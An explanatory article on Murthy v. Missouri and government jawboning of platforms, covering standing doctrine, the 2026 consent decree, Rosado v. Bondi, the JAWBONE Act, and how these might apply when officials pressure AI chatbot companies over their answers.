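# Murthy v. Missouri and government pressure on AI companies

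## The lawsuit over federal pressure on social media companies

*Murthy v. Missouri* is a 2024 U.S. Supreme Court decision about federal officials who pressed social media companies to remove posts on COVID-19 and elections. Two states and five individuals sued, arguing that the officials had used the companies to censor them. The lower courts granted an injunction against the officials, but the Supreme Court reversed it, holding that none of the plaintiffs had shown standing to seek it. The Court did not decide when such pressure breaks the law. Officials have since pressed the makers of AI chatbots about what their products write, so the question now concerns those companies too.

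The First Amendment to the US Constitution bars the government from abridging freedom of speech, but it does not bind private companies. Facebook may delete a post, label it or show it to fewer people. Platforms have a right to police what they carry, as the political scientist John Vile notes in the Free Speech Center's *Murthy v. Missouri (2024)*. But a federal official may not force Facebook to remove protected speech, which is speech the First Amendment bars the government from punishing or suppressing. Most false statements are protected. For example, a wrong claim about a vaccine is usually protected even if a health official thinks it does great harm.

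Jawboning is informal government pressure on a private company to do what officials cannot or do not order by law. Lakier's 2026 law review article, *Enforcing the First Amendment in an Era of Jawboning*, gives the example of President Kennedy, who used the prospect of antitrust investigations and lost Pentagon contracts to hold down steel prices. Jawboning is persuasion, which is lawful, when officials only argue, criticize or make requests, without threatening the company. It is coercion when the company can reasonably understand the pressure as a threat of government punishment, and coercion is unlawful when its aim is to punish or suppress protected speech. Lawyers use the term "intermediary" for the company that carries or produces the speech officials want changed.

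The plaintiffs wanted a preliminary injunction, a court order that restrains a party while the judge is still deciding the case. To get one, they needed standing, the right to bring a case in federal court. Standing requires an injury that the defendant caused and that a court can remedy.

### What officials asked of the platforms

Social media companies were removing false claims well before the disputed federal contacts. According to the US Supreme Court's opinion in *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024), in 2016 Facebook began to fact-check misleading posts about elections and demote them (show them to fewer people). It was deleting false health claims by 2018 and false claims about COVID-19 cures by January 2020.

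The first federal contacts were fairly mild and took place under President Trump. Early in 2020, Facebook asked the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) for reliable information about the virus. Before that year's election, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) met with several platforms. The FBI pointed out posts with false voting information and warned of a possible Russian operation to steal and leak documents. Some companies then banned hacked material. A month before the vote, several of them suppressed a news report about a laptop belonging to Hunter Biden, the Democratic candidate's son, believing it came from such an operation. Until mid-2022, CISA also forwarded other people's complaints about election posts to the platforms, a practice known as switchboarding. It usually included a notice that it would neither reward nor punish a company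 for its decision.

The tone changed in 2021, after President Biden took office. White House staff thought that Facebook was putting people off the new vaccines. In March, Rob Flaherty, the White House director of digital strategy, sent the company an email with the subject line "You are hiding the ball." Andy Slavitt, a senior adviser on the pandemic, added, "Internally we have been considering our options on what to do about it." Facebook replied that it had work to do to gain the White House's trust. It promised to slow the spread of posts that discouraged vaccination and to remove groups and accounts that mostly pushed sensational posts of this kind. It also acknowledged that users' own stories about the vaccines were often true.

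A month later, Facebook and the White House argued over a video in which the television host Tucker Carlson questioned the Johnson & Johnson vaccine. Facebook said the video did not qualify for removal under its policies and that it would demote it instead. Flaherty asked how the video could not violate the rules. "Not for nothing," he wrote, "but last time we did this dance, it ended in an insurrection," referring to the January 6, 2021, attack on the Capitol.

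In July the pressure became public. Surgeon General Vivek Murthy, the federal official who advises the public on health, issued an advisory urging platforms to redesign their recommendation algorithms and penalize repeat offenders. The next day Biden told reporters the platforms were "killing people." Within the week the White House communications director said the administration was reviewing Section 230, which shields platforms from civil liability for their users' posts. Facebook wrote to Murthy that "it's not great to be accused of killing people" and offered to find a way to work together. In August it told Murthy's office that it would tighten its COVID-19 rules again. By the following summer the contacts about COVID-19 had become infrequent.

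### From the complaint to the Supreme Court and back

Missouri and Louisiana filed their complaint on May 5, 2022. Five individuals joined them in August: the doctors Jayanta Bhattacharya, Martin Kulldorff and Aaron Kheriaty, who had questioned lockdowns and mandates; Jim Hoft, owner of the news website The Gateway Pundit; and Jill Hines, a healthcare activist from Louisiana. Judge Terry Doughty of the federal district court in western Louisiana let the plaintiffs demand documents from the government before he ruled.

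On July 4, 2023, Judge Doughty granted most of what the plaintiffs wanted. His *Judgment* (US District Court for the Western District of Louisiana, 2023) listed agencies and then officials by name, starting with the secretary of health, and barred them from "urging, encouraging, pressuring, or inducing in any manner" the removal of protected speech. Fortune (2023) reported that one of the Republican officials behind the suit called the ruling "a blow to censorship." The wording covered persuasion as well as coercion. On its face, it prohibited an official from even politely asking Facebook to take down a false but protected claim about vaccines.

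The Court of Appeals for the Fifth Circuit, which hears appeals from Louisiana, narrowed the order that September. It struck nine of the ten prohibitions and rewrote the remaining one so that officials could not "coerce or significantly encourage" platforms to suppress protected speech. The judges defined significant encouragement as active, meaningful control over a company's decision. They removed the State Department and the National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases from the order. In their final opinion, after a rehearing, they held that the White House, the Surgeon General's office and the FBI had likely coerced the platforms, and that the CDC and CISA had significantly encouraged but not coerced them. Even Techdirt's *5th Circuit Cleans Up District Court’s Silly Jawboning Ruling* (2023), which was scathing about Doughty's ruling, described the narrower order as closer to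 First Amendment law.

The Supreme Court suspended the injunction in October 2023. On June 26, 2024, it reversed the Fifth Circuit 6–3 because no plaintiff had shown a substantial risk that a defendant's pressure would soon lead a platform to restrict that plaintiff's speech. Justice Amy Coney Barrett, writing for the majority, expressed no view on whether the Fifth Circuit had used the right test for unlawful pressure.

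The case went back to Doughty, who agreed with the plaintiffs that the Supreme Court had ruled only on the injunction. In November 2024 he allowed them to gather more evidence of their standing to pursue the lawsuit itself. On his first day back in office, in January 2025, President Trump signed an executive order that accused the Biden administration of censoring Americans through the platforms, so the government being sued now largely agreed with the plaintiffs. Doughty paused the evidence-gathering in February. Bhattacharya left the suit to run the National Institutes of Health, one of the agencies he had been suing, and Kulldorff later took a post in the health department, another defendant.

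### The Twitter Files

Many people know this dispute through the Twitter Files, a series of posts about Twitter's internal documents, but the lawsuit began seven months before the first post. After Elon Musk bought Twitter in October 2022, he gave a small group of writers access to company emails and messages. Matt Taibbi published the first batch on December 2, 2022, and Bari Weiss, Michael Shellenberger and others published later ones.

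The documents included many messages between Twitter and federal agencies. FBI agents sent lists of accounts that they thought broke Twitter's rules and asked the company to review them. Some of the accounts had few followers, and some posted jokes. The Trump White House and the 2020 Biden campaign had also sent requests. Twitter's staff granted some requests and turned down others.

Critics objected that asking a company to check a post against its own rules is not an order. They also pointed out that some of the most famous requests came from Biden's campaign, which was not part of the government in 2020. Taibbi himself wrote that he had seen no evidence of government involvement in Twitter's decision to block the laptop story. Musk claimed the government had paid Twitter millions of dollars to censor people, but the money was about $3.4 million from the FBI to reimburse the company for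 answering legal demands for information.

In June 2023, Twitter's own lawyers told a court that the files did not show the government coercing the company. They were opposing Trump's attempt to revive his lawsuit over his ban from the platform, so they had a reason to argue this, but it contradicted what Musk, Twitter's owner, had been telling the public.

### Censorship campaign or ordinary contacts

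Doughty wrote that the case arguably involved "the most massive attack against free speech in United States' history." Justice Samuel Alito, dissenting with Justices Clarence Thomas and Neil Gorsuch, took a similar view of a smaller part of the record, involving Facebook, the White House, the Surgeon General's office and one plaintiff, Hines. He based his argument on the order of events, in which officials complained and hinted at consequences and Facebook then promised or announced tighter rules, in March, May and August of 2021. Alito also stressed that platforms have much to fear from Washington, including an antitrust suit and the loss of Section 230 protection. At a briefing in May 2021, the White House press secretary, Jen Psaki, asked platforms to stop amplifying untrustworthy content and immediately added that Biden supported "a robust anti-trust program."

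State officials make a broader claim. The Louisiana Attorney General's *Victory for free speech in Louisiana!* cites more than 20,000 pages of documents and describes an extensive censorship campaign that stemmed from the president himself. The page count is weak evidence, since dozens of officials talking to platforms for years would have produced many documents whether or not they threatened anyone.

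On the other reading, officials had ordinary contact with the companies, and the companies made the decisions. The majority noted that Facebook had announced an expansion of its COVID-19 rules in early February 2021, before White House staff contacted it, and that platforms told the White House several times that posts it had flagged did not break their rules. Platforms also approached the CDC on their own initiative for fact checks. Mike Masnick, in *murthy v. missouri*, a page of posts on the technology site Techdirt, calls the administration's communications perfectly reasonable and non-coercive. That fairly describes most of what the CDC and CISA sent, but it is hard to reconcile with Slavitt's remark about "considering our options."

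Some of the evidence for a campaign did not survive a second look. Barrett wrote that many of Doughty's factual findings "appear to be clearly erroneous," and she gave examples:

- Doughty found that a flood of censorship requests from the White House had led Twitter to create a faster channel for handling them. In the documents he cited, an official had asked Twitter to remove an account impersonating Biden's granddaughter, and Twitter had told him about a portal for reporting similar problems.
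- As proof that the defendants had publicly called for censorship, he cited statements by members of Congress, who were not defendants.
- He found that Facebook had agreed to censor posts that did not violate its policies. Facebook had actually said that certain posts did not qualify for removal under its policies but did qualify for milder treatment.

Masnick also points out that Doughty treated an expletive-laden email from a Biden official to Instagram as proof of coercion, when the official was complaining that Biden's own account could not gain followers.

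The correction about Facebook's policies is narrow, because Facebook did limit the reach of posts that it would not delete, and the White House did press it to do more. But Doughty's finding was wrong as written. The Missouri Attorney General's *Missouri Leads In First Amendment Victory*, a press release from 2026, lists much the same claim without mentioning the correction.

In August 2024, two months after the ruling, Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook's parent company Meta, wrote to the House Judiciary Committee that senior Biden administration officials had repeatedly pressed his staff for months to censor COVID-19 content, including humor and satire. He called the pressure wrong and regretted not having spoken out against it, but he also wrote that the decisions to take content down had been the company's own. Both sides could therefore cite the letter. It is direct testimony that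 the pressure was real and unwelcome, but much weaker evidence of what Facebook would have done without it. Zuckerberg was also writing to a committee whose chairman had spent years attacking the administration on this subject.

By historical standards, the federal pressure on social media companies did not work especially well. Lakier compares it with the 1950s, when police and prosecutors pressured booksellers and movie theaters to drop titles they disliked and got almost complete compliance. In 1971 the Federal Communications Commission, which licenses broadcasters, circulated a list of twenty-two songs with supposed drug lyrics, and radio stations across the country stopped playing them. The COVID-era effort had by comparison a "very mixed record of success," perhaps because the targets were so large and powerful. Her main citation for the platforms' refusals is the Biden administration's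 own brief, which is not a neutral source, but the examples in the majority opinion also support her claim. On her account of the law, an attempt at coercion is unlawful even when it fails, so she does not offer the poor results as an excuse.

The current record supports calling the White House's treatment of Facebook in 2021 a pressure campaign, which probably led Facebook to change some of its rules. It does not show that the federal government as a whole was running the platforms' moderation.

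### The consent decree of March 2026

The parties settled before any court resolved the argument. They signed a consent decree, a settlement that a court approves and can enforce as an order. The decree is dated March 23, 2026, and Scarcella reported for Reuters that the parties filed it the next day. Doughty approved it on March 25. McFarland (2026) reported the approval in *Biden-Era Social Media Censorship Lawsuit Ends*, and the plaintiffs' lawyer John Vecchione (2026) gives the same date in *A Consent Decree for Freedom of Speech*.

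In the US District Court for the Western District of Louisiana's *Consent Decree*, the parties agreed that nobody should treat the settlement as an admission on any issue of law or fact, except where the text explicitly states one. The passages about censorship are either the plaintiffs' allegations, presented as such, or quotations from Trump's executive order. The text therefore does not support Vecchione's description of the decree as an admission that the government wrongfully suppressed Americans' speech for years, or the Missouri Attorney General's announcement that it acknowledges censorship by the Biden administration. In their own words, the parties accept the general points that the First Amendment applies to modern technology and that calling speech "misinformation" does not strip it of protection. They also state as a principle that the government cannot threaten social media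 companies into suppressing protected speech, but the court cannot enforce that paragraph.

Under the enforceable part, the Surgeon General, the CDC and CISA may not threaten social media companies with legal, regulatory or economic punishment to make them remove or suppress protected speech, and may not "unilaterally direct or veto" their moderation decisions. Agency staff may still give companies information and say that a post is wrong, as long as they make no threat. The ban protects only the plaintiffs' own content, which means posts by Hines, Kheriaty and Hoft and posts by Missouri and Louisiana officials and agencies in their official capacity. It does not protect posts by ordinary Missouri residents. The ban lasts ten years and covers only Facebook, Instagram, X, LinkedIn and YouTube.

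A plaintiff who suspects a violation must first notify the agency and give it at least fifteen business days to investigate and correct it. After that, the court can only order the agency to remove or retract the offending statement, declare the statement void, or both. If the CDC threatened Facebook and Facebook deleted one of Hines's posts, the court could order the CDC to retract the threat, but the decree would give Hines no way to get the post back. The lawyers' fees are also less certain than Missouri's press release suggests. The government agreed not to contest that the plaintiffs count as the winning side when they ask for fees, but the decree itself orders no payment.

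Eugene Volokh, a First Amendment scholar who sits on the advisory board of the group that represented Hines and Kheriaty, told McFarland that the plaintiffs had won, though narrowly, because Trump was elected. He added that the decree sets no binding precedent, but later plaintiffs can cite it to support their cases. According to a more critical analysis in Lawfare, once the administration changed, both sides benefited from turning disputed allegations into court-approved documents. In May, the Justice Department (2026) announced another such settlement in *Berenson v. Biden*, a suit alleging that the Biden administration had induced Twitter to suppress a user's speech.

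The decree does not bind the FBI or the White House, although the emails from Flaherty and Slavitt at the White House were the strongest evidence in the case. It covers only the companies it lists and protects only what the plaintiffs post on social media, so an official who threatened an AI company over its chatbot's answers would not violate it.

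## Who can sue when a company gives way to officials

People not covered by the consent decree have to bring their own lawsuit if they think officials have pushed a company into suppressing speech. The *Murthy* majority made it hard for them to establish standing, the first stage of such a lawsuit.

The *Murthy* plaintiffs sued the officials, not the platforms that had restricted their posts. A federal court cannot remedy an injury caused by the independent choice of someone outside the case, so the plaintiffs had to show that the platforms would "likely react in predictable ways" to official pressure. They also sought only an injunction, which governs future conduct, so past restrictions on their posts mattered only as evidence of what would happen next. The US Supreme Court noted that if they had sought money for past harm, the deciding question would have been whether that harm could be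 traced to the officials.

### What the majority required

Under Justice Barrett's opinion, a plaintiff who wants an injunction has to show four things:

1. A particular official pressed a particular platform about a particular topic, and the platform then restricted the plaintiff's speech on that topic.
2. The platform acted at least partly because of the pressure, and not simply for reasons of its own.
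3. The same thing is likely to happen to the plaintiff again soon.
4. A court order against the official would probably help.

The Fifth Circuit had reasoned more generally that officials had pressed the platforms for years to suppress certain views and the platforms had suppressed them, so the pressure probably contributed to each decision. Barrett rejected this because the platforms had begun suppressing such views before the pressure started, had their own reasons for doing so, and sometimes refused officials' requests.

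Most of the plaintiffs could not connect a restriction to earlier pressure by a particular official on the same platform. The states relied on a Louisiana legislator's post about children and the vaccine, which Facebook had flagged and demoted. They never said when, so it was unclear whether Facebook acted before or after it revised its rules with the CDC. Kulldorff complained about restrictions on Twitter and LinkedIn, but the evidence of pressure concerned Facebook, and the record showed no White House contact with LinkedIn. Hoft's main example was his brother's tweet about Hunter Biden, which Twitter had restricted under its rule against sharing intimate images without consent.

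### Why Jill Hines lost

Of the plaintiffs, Hines came closest to establishing standing to sue. She helped run Health Freedom Louisiana, a group that campaigned against mask and vaccine mandates. Facebook began reducing the reach of her pages in October 2020, before the White House started contacting the company and before most of the CDC's contacts with it.

In July 2021, Facebook deleted one of the discussion groups run by Hines's organization. Three months earlier, a White House official had suggested, among other things, that Facebook stop recommending groups with a history of vaccine misinformation. That suggestion was about recommending groups, not deleting them, and Facebook had replied that it no longer recommended any health groups. In April 2023, Facebook warned Hines for reposting something by Robert F. Kennedy Jr. The White House had asked Facebook to remove Kennedy's account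 two years before, but there was no evidence that it had asked for action against everyone who shared his posts.

Hines had slightly better evidence linking Facebook's restrictions to the CDC. In May 2022, Facebook restricted her account over an article about myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart, in vaccinated teenagers. A little over a year earlier, the CDC had warned Facebook about unsupported claims of vaccine side effects. The warning did not mention myocarditis, but Barrett accepted that the article belonged to the same category. Facebook had also fact-checked Hines's posts about vaccines and pregnancy, a topic the CDC had raised, but she gave no dates.

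Barrett credited Hines with "one or two potentially viable links" and assumed for the sake of argument that they were enough to tie past restrictions to the government. Hines still lost because she could not show that government pressure would lead to more restrictions. By the time she joined the suit in August 2022, the White House and the Surgeon General's office had almost stopped contacting platforms about COVID-19 misinformation, and the CDC had ended its meetings with them in March. An injunction would probably not have helped her either. Facebook was still restricting her vaccine posts in the spring of 2023, while the government was winding down its pandemic response, so it was apparently enforcing its rules without government pressure.

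The plaintiffs also argued that the First Amendment gave them a "right to listen," so they were injured when a platform suppressed other people's posts. Barrett called this theory "startlingly broad" because it would let any user sue over anyone's censorship. The Court has let listeners sue only when they have a concrete, specific connection to the speaker. In 1972, it let professors challenge the denial of a visa to someone they had invited to a conference, and in 1976 it let people who bought prescription drugs challenge a ban on advertising the prices. The *Murthy* plaintiffs could not identify any removed post whose loss had harmed them.

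### Alito's dissent and the majority's answer

Justice Alito thought Hines had traced her injuries to the White House "with room to spare." He relied on a 2019 case in which New York challenged a citizenship question on the census. New York's injury also depended on other people's choices. It feared that some noncitizens would not return the form because of the question, and that the state would lose money and a seat in Congress as a result. The Court let New York sue without asking which households the question had deterred. Alito wanted the same treatment for Hines. He argued that Facebook made its decisions under its rules and that the White House had got Facebook to tighten those rules, so some of the decisions against Hines must have resulted from White House pressure. He also saw no reason to think that a threat stops having an effect when officials stop repeating it.

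Barrett answered most of this in footnotes. In the census case, the evidence showed that the question lowered response rates, whereas Facebook had restricted Hines before the White House was involved. Hines had never claimed some of the links Alito drew, and Barrett did not think judges should search a record of more than 26,000 pages to build a plaintiff's case for her. Barrett accepted that Facebook might still be enforcing a rule it had adopted under pressure. In that case the injury would be traceable to the White House, but if the officials had already stopped pressing, ordering them to stop would not remedy it.

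Alito's wider complaint was that officials who read *Murthy* together with *NRA v. Vullo*, a ruling from the same term about a regulator's blunt threats to insurers, would learn that coercion may go unpunished if they carry it out with "enough sophistication." On the day of the decision, Sperry (2024) similarly wrote in *What Does Murthy v Missouri Mean for Online Speech?* that "challenging backdoor censorship just got a lot harder."

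The majority did not really answer this. It came closest in its last paragraph, where it said that standing rules keep courts from exercising general oversight of the other branches of government. That is a reason to accept the problem, but it does not solve it. The majority probably had the better argument about future harm to Hines, since the contacts had largely stopped before she sued. But the critics are right about the incentive. Under this test, an official is safest pressing a company in private, spreading the requests over several people and topics, and stopping before anyone finds out.

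### Rosado v. Bondi

Officials in the next administration were much less discreet. Kassandra Rosado ran a Facebook group called "ICE Sightings – Chicagoland," for sharing sightings of Immigration and Customs Enforcement agents. A company called Kreisau Group made Eyes Up, an app for saving and watching videos of the agency's activity. Rosado and Kreisau sued in February 2026, according to *Rosado v. Bondi*, an entry in Clearinghouse's database of civil rights cases. They alleged that then-Attorney General Pamela Bondi and then-Homeland Security Secretary Kristi Noem had coerced Facebook into disabling the group and Apple into removing the app from its App Store.

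On April 17, Judge Jorge Alonso of the federal district court in Chicago agreed to grant a preliminary injunction. He found standing because Facebook and Apple had earlier reviewed the content and accepted it, they reversed themselves immediately after officials contacted them, and officials then publicly took credit. The earlier reviews made it hard to argue that the companies had acted for their own reasons, the argument that had hurt Hines most. The group and the app were also still down, so the plaintiffs did not have to predict a new injury. A company that has accepted content before may well restore it once the threat is gone.

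| What the plaintiff must show | Hines | Rosado and Kreisau Group |
|---|---|---|
| Pressure came first, on the same platform and topic | Mostly not: Facebook began restricting her before most of the contacts, and few posts matched what officials had raised | Yes: the companies acted right after officials contacted them |
| The company was not acting for its own reasons | Doubtful: Facebook was already enforcing its own COVID-19 rules | Yes: both companies had reviewed the content and accepted it |
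| Future or continuing injury | No: the contacts had nearly stopped when she sued | Yes: the group and the app were still down |
| A court order would help | Unlikely: Facebook kept enforcing its rules without pressure | Plausible: the companies might restore what they had accepted before |
| Result | No standing | Standing, at a preliminary stage |

*Order Granting Planitiff’s Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois, May 5, 2026) bars the defendants and their staff from pressing Facebook or Apple to keep the group or the app down, and from threatening either company for restoring them. The government also had to email the order to both companies, including the people officials had first contacted. The order does not require Facebook or Apple to restore the group or the app.

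The government does not seem to have appealed. Clearinghouse's copy of the docket listed no notice of appeal as of October 22, 2026, and the usual sixty days for appealing the injunction ended in early July. Instead, the government asked Alonso to dismiss the case. He refused on August 4 and told the parties to continue gathering evidence, with a deadline of November 20.

*Rosado* is one trial judge's preliminary ruling, and other courts do not have to follow it. The evidence was unusually strong, partly because officials boasted about what they had done. A parallel suit in Washington concerns ICEBlock, another app that Apple removed. The plaintiffs there make a similar argument about traceability in a brief posted by the digital rights group EFF (2026).

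### Applying the test to a chatbot

No court has decided who may sue when officials pressure an AI company over the text, images or other material its system produces for users. Any application of *Murthy* to such a dispute is therefore analysis rather than settled law.

Suppose a chatbot tells people who ask about a vaccine that one published study found a rare side effect. A health official threatens the company with an investigation, and two months later the chatbot no longer mentions the study.

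A user who wanted that information would be suing as a listener. Her case is stronger than the *Murthy* plaintiffs' in one respect, because she asked a specific question and can name what is missing from the answer, as the drug buyers could in 1976. But those buyers challenged a law that openly kept prices from them, while she would have to prove that the official caused the change. A court might also doubt that she has a specific connection to the speaker when the same chatbot answers millions of people. Her case would look more like Rosado's if the company had closed her account or blocked her messages because of the pressure, since she would then be complaining about restrictions on her own speech.

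The scientist who wrote the study has lost some readers, but nobody has removed anything she published, and she has no right to be mentioned by a private company's chatbot. If the chatbot began calling her a fraud, the damage to her reputation would be the kind of injury that courts recognize. She would still have to trace that damage to the official, and suing the company for defamation might be easier.

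Both would find the change harder to trace than a deleted post. A post disappears on a particular date, and the platform often tells the user which rule it broke. A chatbot's answers vary from one attempt to the next even when the company has changed nothing, so to prove a change, the user would need saved answers to the same question, asked many times before and after the threat. If the study came up in 70 of 100 answers in March and in 5 of 100 in May, the company almost certainly changed something, but the user could not tell why from those numbers.

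How the company made the change also matters. The quick way is to edit the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before each conversation. Users usually cannot see it, although some companies publish theirs. If the company keeps dated versions, a plaintiff in a lawsuit might find an instruction to leave out the study, written the day after the official called, which would be nearly as good as the evidence in *Rosado*.

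A change made in training is much harder to trace to an official's pressure. Training adjusts the many numbers that determine how the model responds, and the company may release the result months later together with many unrelated changes. Nobody can inspect the finished model and find a written instruction to omit the study. The company will probably also have its own reasons for revising medical answers, such as accuracy or fear of lawsuits, and Hines's case shows how much such reasons weaken a claim. Even a plaintiff who proved the link might gain little, because an order against the official would not make the company retrain the model.

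The company itself has none of these problems. The official has threatened it directly, so its injury does not depend on anyone else's choice, and it knows what it changed and why. Anthropic sued in 2026 when the Pentagon took measures against it. But a company may prefer to comply, because fighting an investigation can cost far more than changing one answer, and it may need the same administration's goodwill on other matters. Alito quoted internal Facebook messages from 2021 that show this reasoning. In one, someone at the company argued against a long quarrel with the White House over COVID-19 posts "given the bigger fish we have to fry with the Administration," such as a dispute over data transfers from Europe.

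A company that gives in also has a reason to deny it, and that denial becomes evidence against any user who tries to sue. The Senate Commerce Committee's *The JAWBONE Act*, a one-page summary of a bill on jawboning, notes that companies are reluctant to accuse the government and instead say they acted independently.

### The JAWBONE Act

The bill would remove some of these obstacles, and it names AI companies. Senators Ted Cruz, a Republican, and Ron Wyden, a Democrat, introduced it in June 2026 as S. 4749. In the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cruz, Wyden Introduce Legislation to Guard First Amendment Speech Rights*, Cruz blames the Biden administration for using CISA against critics of vaccine mandates, while Wyden's main example of government pressure is President Trump threatening cable companies over late-night shows.

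As introduced, the U.S. Senate's *JAWBONE Act* (2026) would forbid federal agencies and employees to coerce, or try to coerce, a broadcaster, an online service or a provider of an AI system into changing the protected speech it carries. For an AI system, this includes adding, altering or removing information that the system generates. To "coerce" means to take "harmful, hostile, or unfavorable action," to threaten it, or to imply that it might happen. Judges would consider eight factors:

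- the wording and tone of the message
- the government's regulatory power over the company
- any mention of adverse consequences
- whether the message was private or public
- whether it included a disclaimer that it had no legal force
- whether it contained facts the company could use
- whether it was meant to help the company follow existing law
- whether it led the company to act against its own policies

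The bill exempts lawful investigations that respect the First Amendment, actions under a court warrant, and instructions about the government's own use of a service. An official who relies on an exemption would have to prove that it applies.

People harmed by a violation could sue even if the company had refused to give in, and they could claim damages as well as an injunction. Someone like Hines who sued for damages would no longer have to show that the White House was likely to press Facebook again, or that an order would change Facebook's behavior. She would still have to trace at least one past restriction to an official. If the government moved to dismiss the case for lack of standing, the judge could first allow her thirty days to gather evidence, and thirty more for good cause.

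The bill would also create a public log of agencies' messages to these companies about speech, including messages about a company's general policies. Agencies would have to report the messages at least every 120 days. A website would summarize each message and identify any request to change content, though officials could redact some details. The log would leave out classified material and exempt messages. It could help the user in the chatbot example by providing a date and a request to compare with the change in the answers. But it would depend on officials reporting their own messages, and officials who make threats have the most reason not to report them.

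Early reactions were mostly favorable. The American Civil Liberties Union and the Knight First Amendment Institute support the bill, as do several conservative groups. Techdirt's *Wyden And Cruz Team Up On A Bill To Stop Government Jawboning* (2026) called some of the bill's premises silly but the law itself "not bad."

The bill's phrase "unfavorable action" is vague, and a cautious official might stop sending even useful warnings, such as those about foreign election interference. Congress also cannot waive the Constitution's requirement of an injury. If an AI company ignores a threat and its chatbot answers as before, its users have lost nothing, so the right to sue over failed attempts would mainly help the company. The bill would let state attorneys general sue on behalf of their residents, but the *Murthy* majority said that states lack standing to do this against the federal government,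 and courts would have to decide whether a statute can change that. Officials could also argue that the bill does not cover a chatbot's answers because they are not protected speech.

The Senate Commerce Committee approved an amended version of the bill on September 16, 2026 (Shepardson, *US Senate panel approves bill to bar government officials from pressuring networks*, Reuters, 2026). To become law, the bill would still have to pass the full Senate and the House, and then the president would have to sign it or Congress would have to override his veto.

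## How to tell unlawful pressure from persuasion, with two inquiries into chatbots

A plaintiff who establishes standing must still show that the official broke the law. *Murthy* left that question open, so the test comes from two other Supreme Court cases, *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963) and *NRA v. Vullo*, which the Court decided four weeks before *Murthy*.

### Rhode Island's booksellers and the NRA's insurers

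In the 1950s, Rhode Island created a Commission to Encourage Morality in Youth. It sent distributors lists of books and magazines it considered objectionable for young readers, and police officers followed up with visits. The commission could only recommend prosecution, but the distributors pulled the titles anyway. In *Bantam Books, Inc. v. Sullivan*, the US Supreme Court held that this system violated the First Amendment. The Court considered it more dangerous to free speech than a criminal law, because a bookseller charged with obscenity gets a trial before the state suppresses the book.

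*Vullo* involved subtler pressure. Maria Vullo ran the New York agency that regulates banks and insurers. She was investigating insurance policies sold under the National Rifle Association's name, some of which broke state law. The NRA alleged that after a 2018 school shooting in Florida, she privately told one insurer that she would overlook unrelated violations if it stopped providing such policies. She also published letters urging banks and insurers to consider the "reputational risks" of dealing with the NRA. Several companies cut ties, one allegedly because it feared losing its license.

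The Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit, which covers New York, threw the case out. It found the letters even-handed and thought Vullo was simply enforcing insurance law. The Supreme Court unanimously disagreed. Justice Sotomayor's opinion in *National Rifle Association of America v. Maria T. Vullo* (2024) began with the sixty-year-old rule that officials may not threaten a third party to suppress speech they dislike. A plaintiff has to show that the official's conduct, seen in context, could reasonably be understood as a threat of government punishment, and that its purpose was to punish or suppress speech. An offer of leniency can be as coercive as a threat. Although the insurers had broken the law, Vullo could not enforce it in order to silence the NRA.

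Courts usually consider four things: the message's wording and tone, the official's power over the company, any mention of consequences, and whether the company took the message as a threat. The first three are also on the JAWBONE Act's list.

Justice Neil Gorsuch stressed in a separate opinion that these are only "guideposts," as SCOTUSblog reported. A politely worded letter can be coercive, depending on which regulator sends it and when.

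The Court did not find that Vullo had done any of this. *A Unanimous Court Sides with the NRA in Free Speech Case* (The Regulatory Review, 2024) explains that the Court had to assume the NRA's allegations were true. Her lawyer, Neal Katyal, said in a statement carried by the ABA Journal that the account of her private meetings was false. In July 2025, the Second Circuit held that she had qualified immunity, which spares officials from paying damages unless earlier cases had clearly shown that their conduct was unlawful. An official who tries a new form of pressure may therefore avoid paying damages even if a court later rules it unlawful.

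### How strong the threat must be

Before *Vullo*, some courts required a very strong threat. In 1984, the Third Circuit considered a Pennsylvania town that had asked a bank to remove billboards from the bank's land and hinted at legal proceedings. The bank's manager testified that the bank agreed partly to stay on good terms with the town. The court still found no coercion, in part because the town could threaten nothing worse than a zoning case. In 1997, a judge in Washington held that National Public Radio could have resisted members of Congress who allegedly threatened its funding over a commentator. As recently as 2023, the Ninth Circuit looked for threats that "overwhelm the private party."

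Other courts required much less. In 2015, the Seventh Circuit ruled against a Chicago-area sheriff who had urged two credit card companies to stop processing payments for the classified ads site Backpage. It did so even though the sheriff had no power to prosecute the companies under the laws he cited and they denied that he had coerced them.

Lakier argues that *Vullo* settles the disagreement in favor of the broader rule. On her reading, officials may never intentionally use a threat or a promise to get a company to suppress speech, however mild the threat and whether or not it works. Her main reason is that companies often give in to pressure that a judge would consider resistible, because they care less about the speech than the speaker does and have more to lose from angering a regulator. A rule based only on whether the company could have resisted would miss most of these cases.

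Lakier concedes that the Court did not expressly reject the narrower decisions, so lower courts may keep following them. Bloomberg Law's *NRA Ruling Doesn’t Clarify Boundaries of Official Censorship* (2024) is more critical of the ruling, which it says "poses as many questions as answers." Lakier is more convincing on mild and indirect threats, since the threats the NRA described were both mild and indirect. Her claim about failed threats is probably right too, but it rests on a remark that the company's reaction is just one of the guideposts.

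Daphne Keller, a scholar of platform regulation, worries about the opposite mistake. In a 2023 essay that Lakier quotes, she argued that officials should be able to "yell at" platforms. Voters elect politicians to pursue certain policies, she reasoned, so it would be perverse if politicians could no longer argue for those policies once in office. She was responding to the Fifth Circuit, which had treated the harsh language of Biden's officials as a sign of coercion.

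Lakier agrees with much of this. In her view, Biden could lawfully say that platforms were killing people as long as he did not attach a threat. She would also let an official denounce a company at a press conference, but she would forbid him to tell the company privately that he will do so unless it removes something. Courts have been reluctant to go that far, because criticizing companies is part of an official's job.

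Lakier also thinks the Fifth Circuit was wrong about the FBI. That court found the bureau's polite requests coercive because of its power as a law enforcement agency. Under *Vullo*, an official's power is relevant but does not decide the case.

### Whether a chatbot's answers count as speech

The NRA's advocacy was plainly speech. It is less clear that a chatbot's answers are, and the Supreme Court has not decided.

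The closest Supreme Court case is *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), about Florida and Texas laws that limited how platforms moderate posts. The majority said a platform expresses itself when it selects and arranges other people's posts according to its own rules. It left open whether the same is true of a feed that responds only to users' behavior. In a separate opinion, Justice Barrett asked whether a company would still be expressing itself if it let an AI tool decide which posts to remove.

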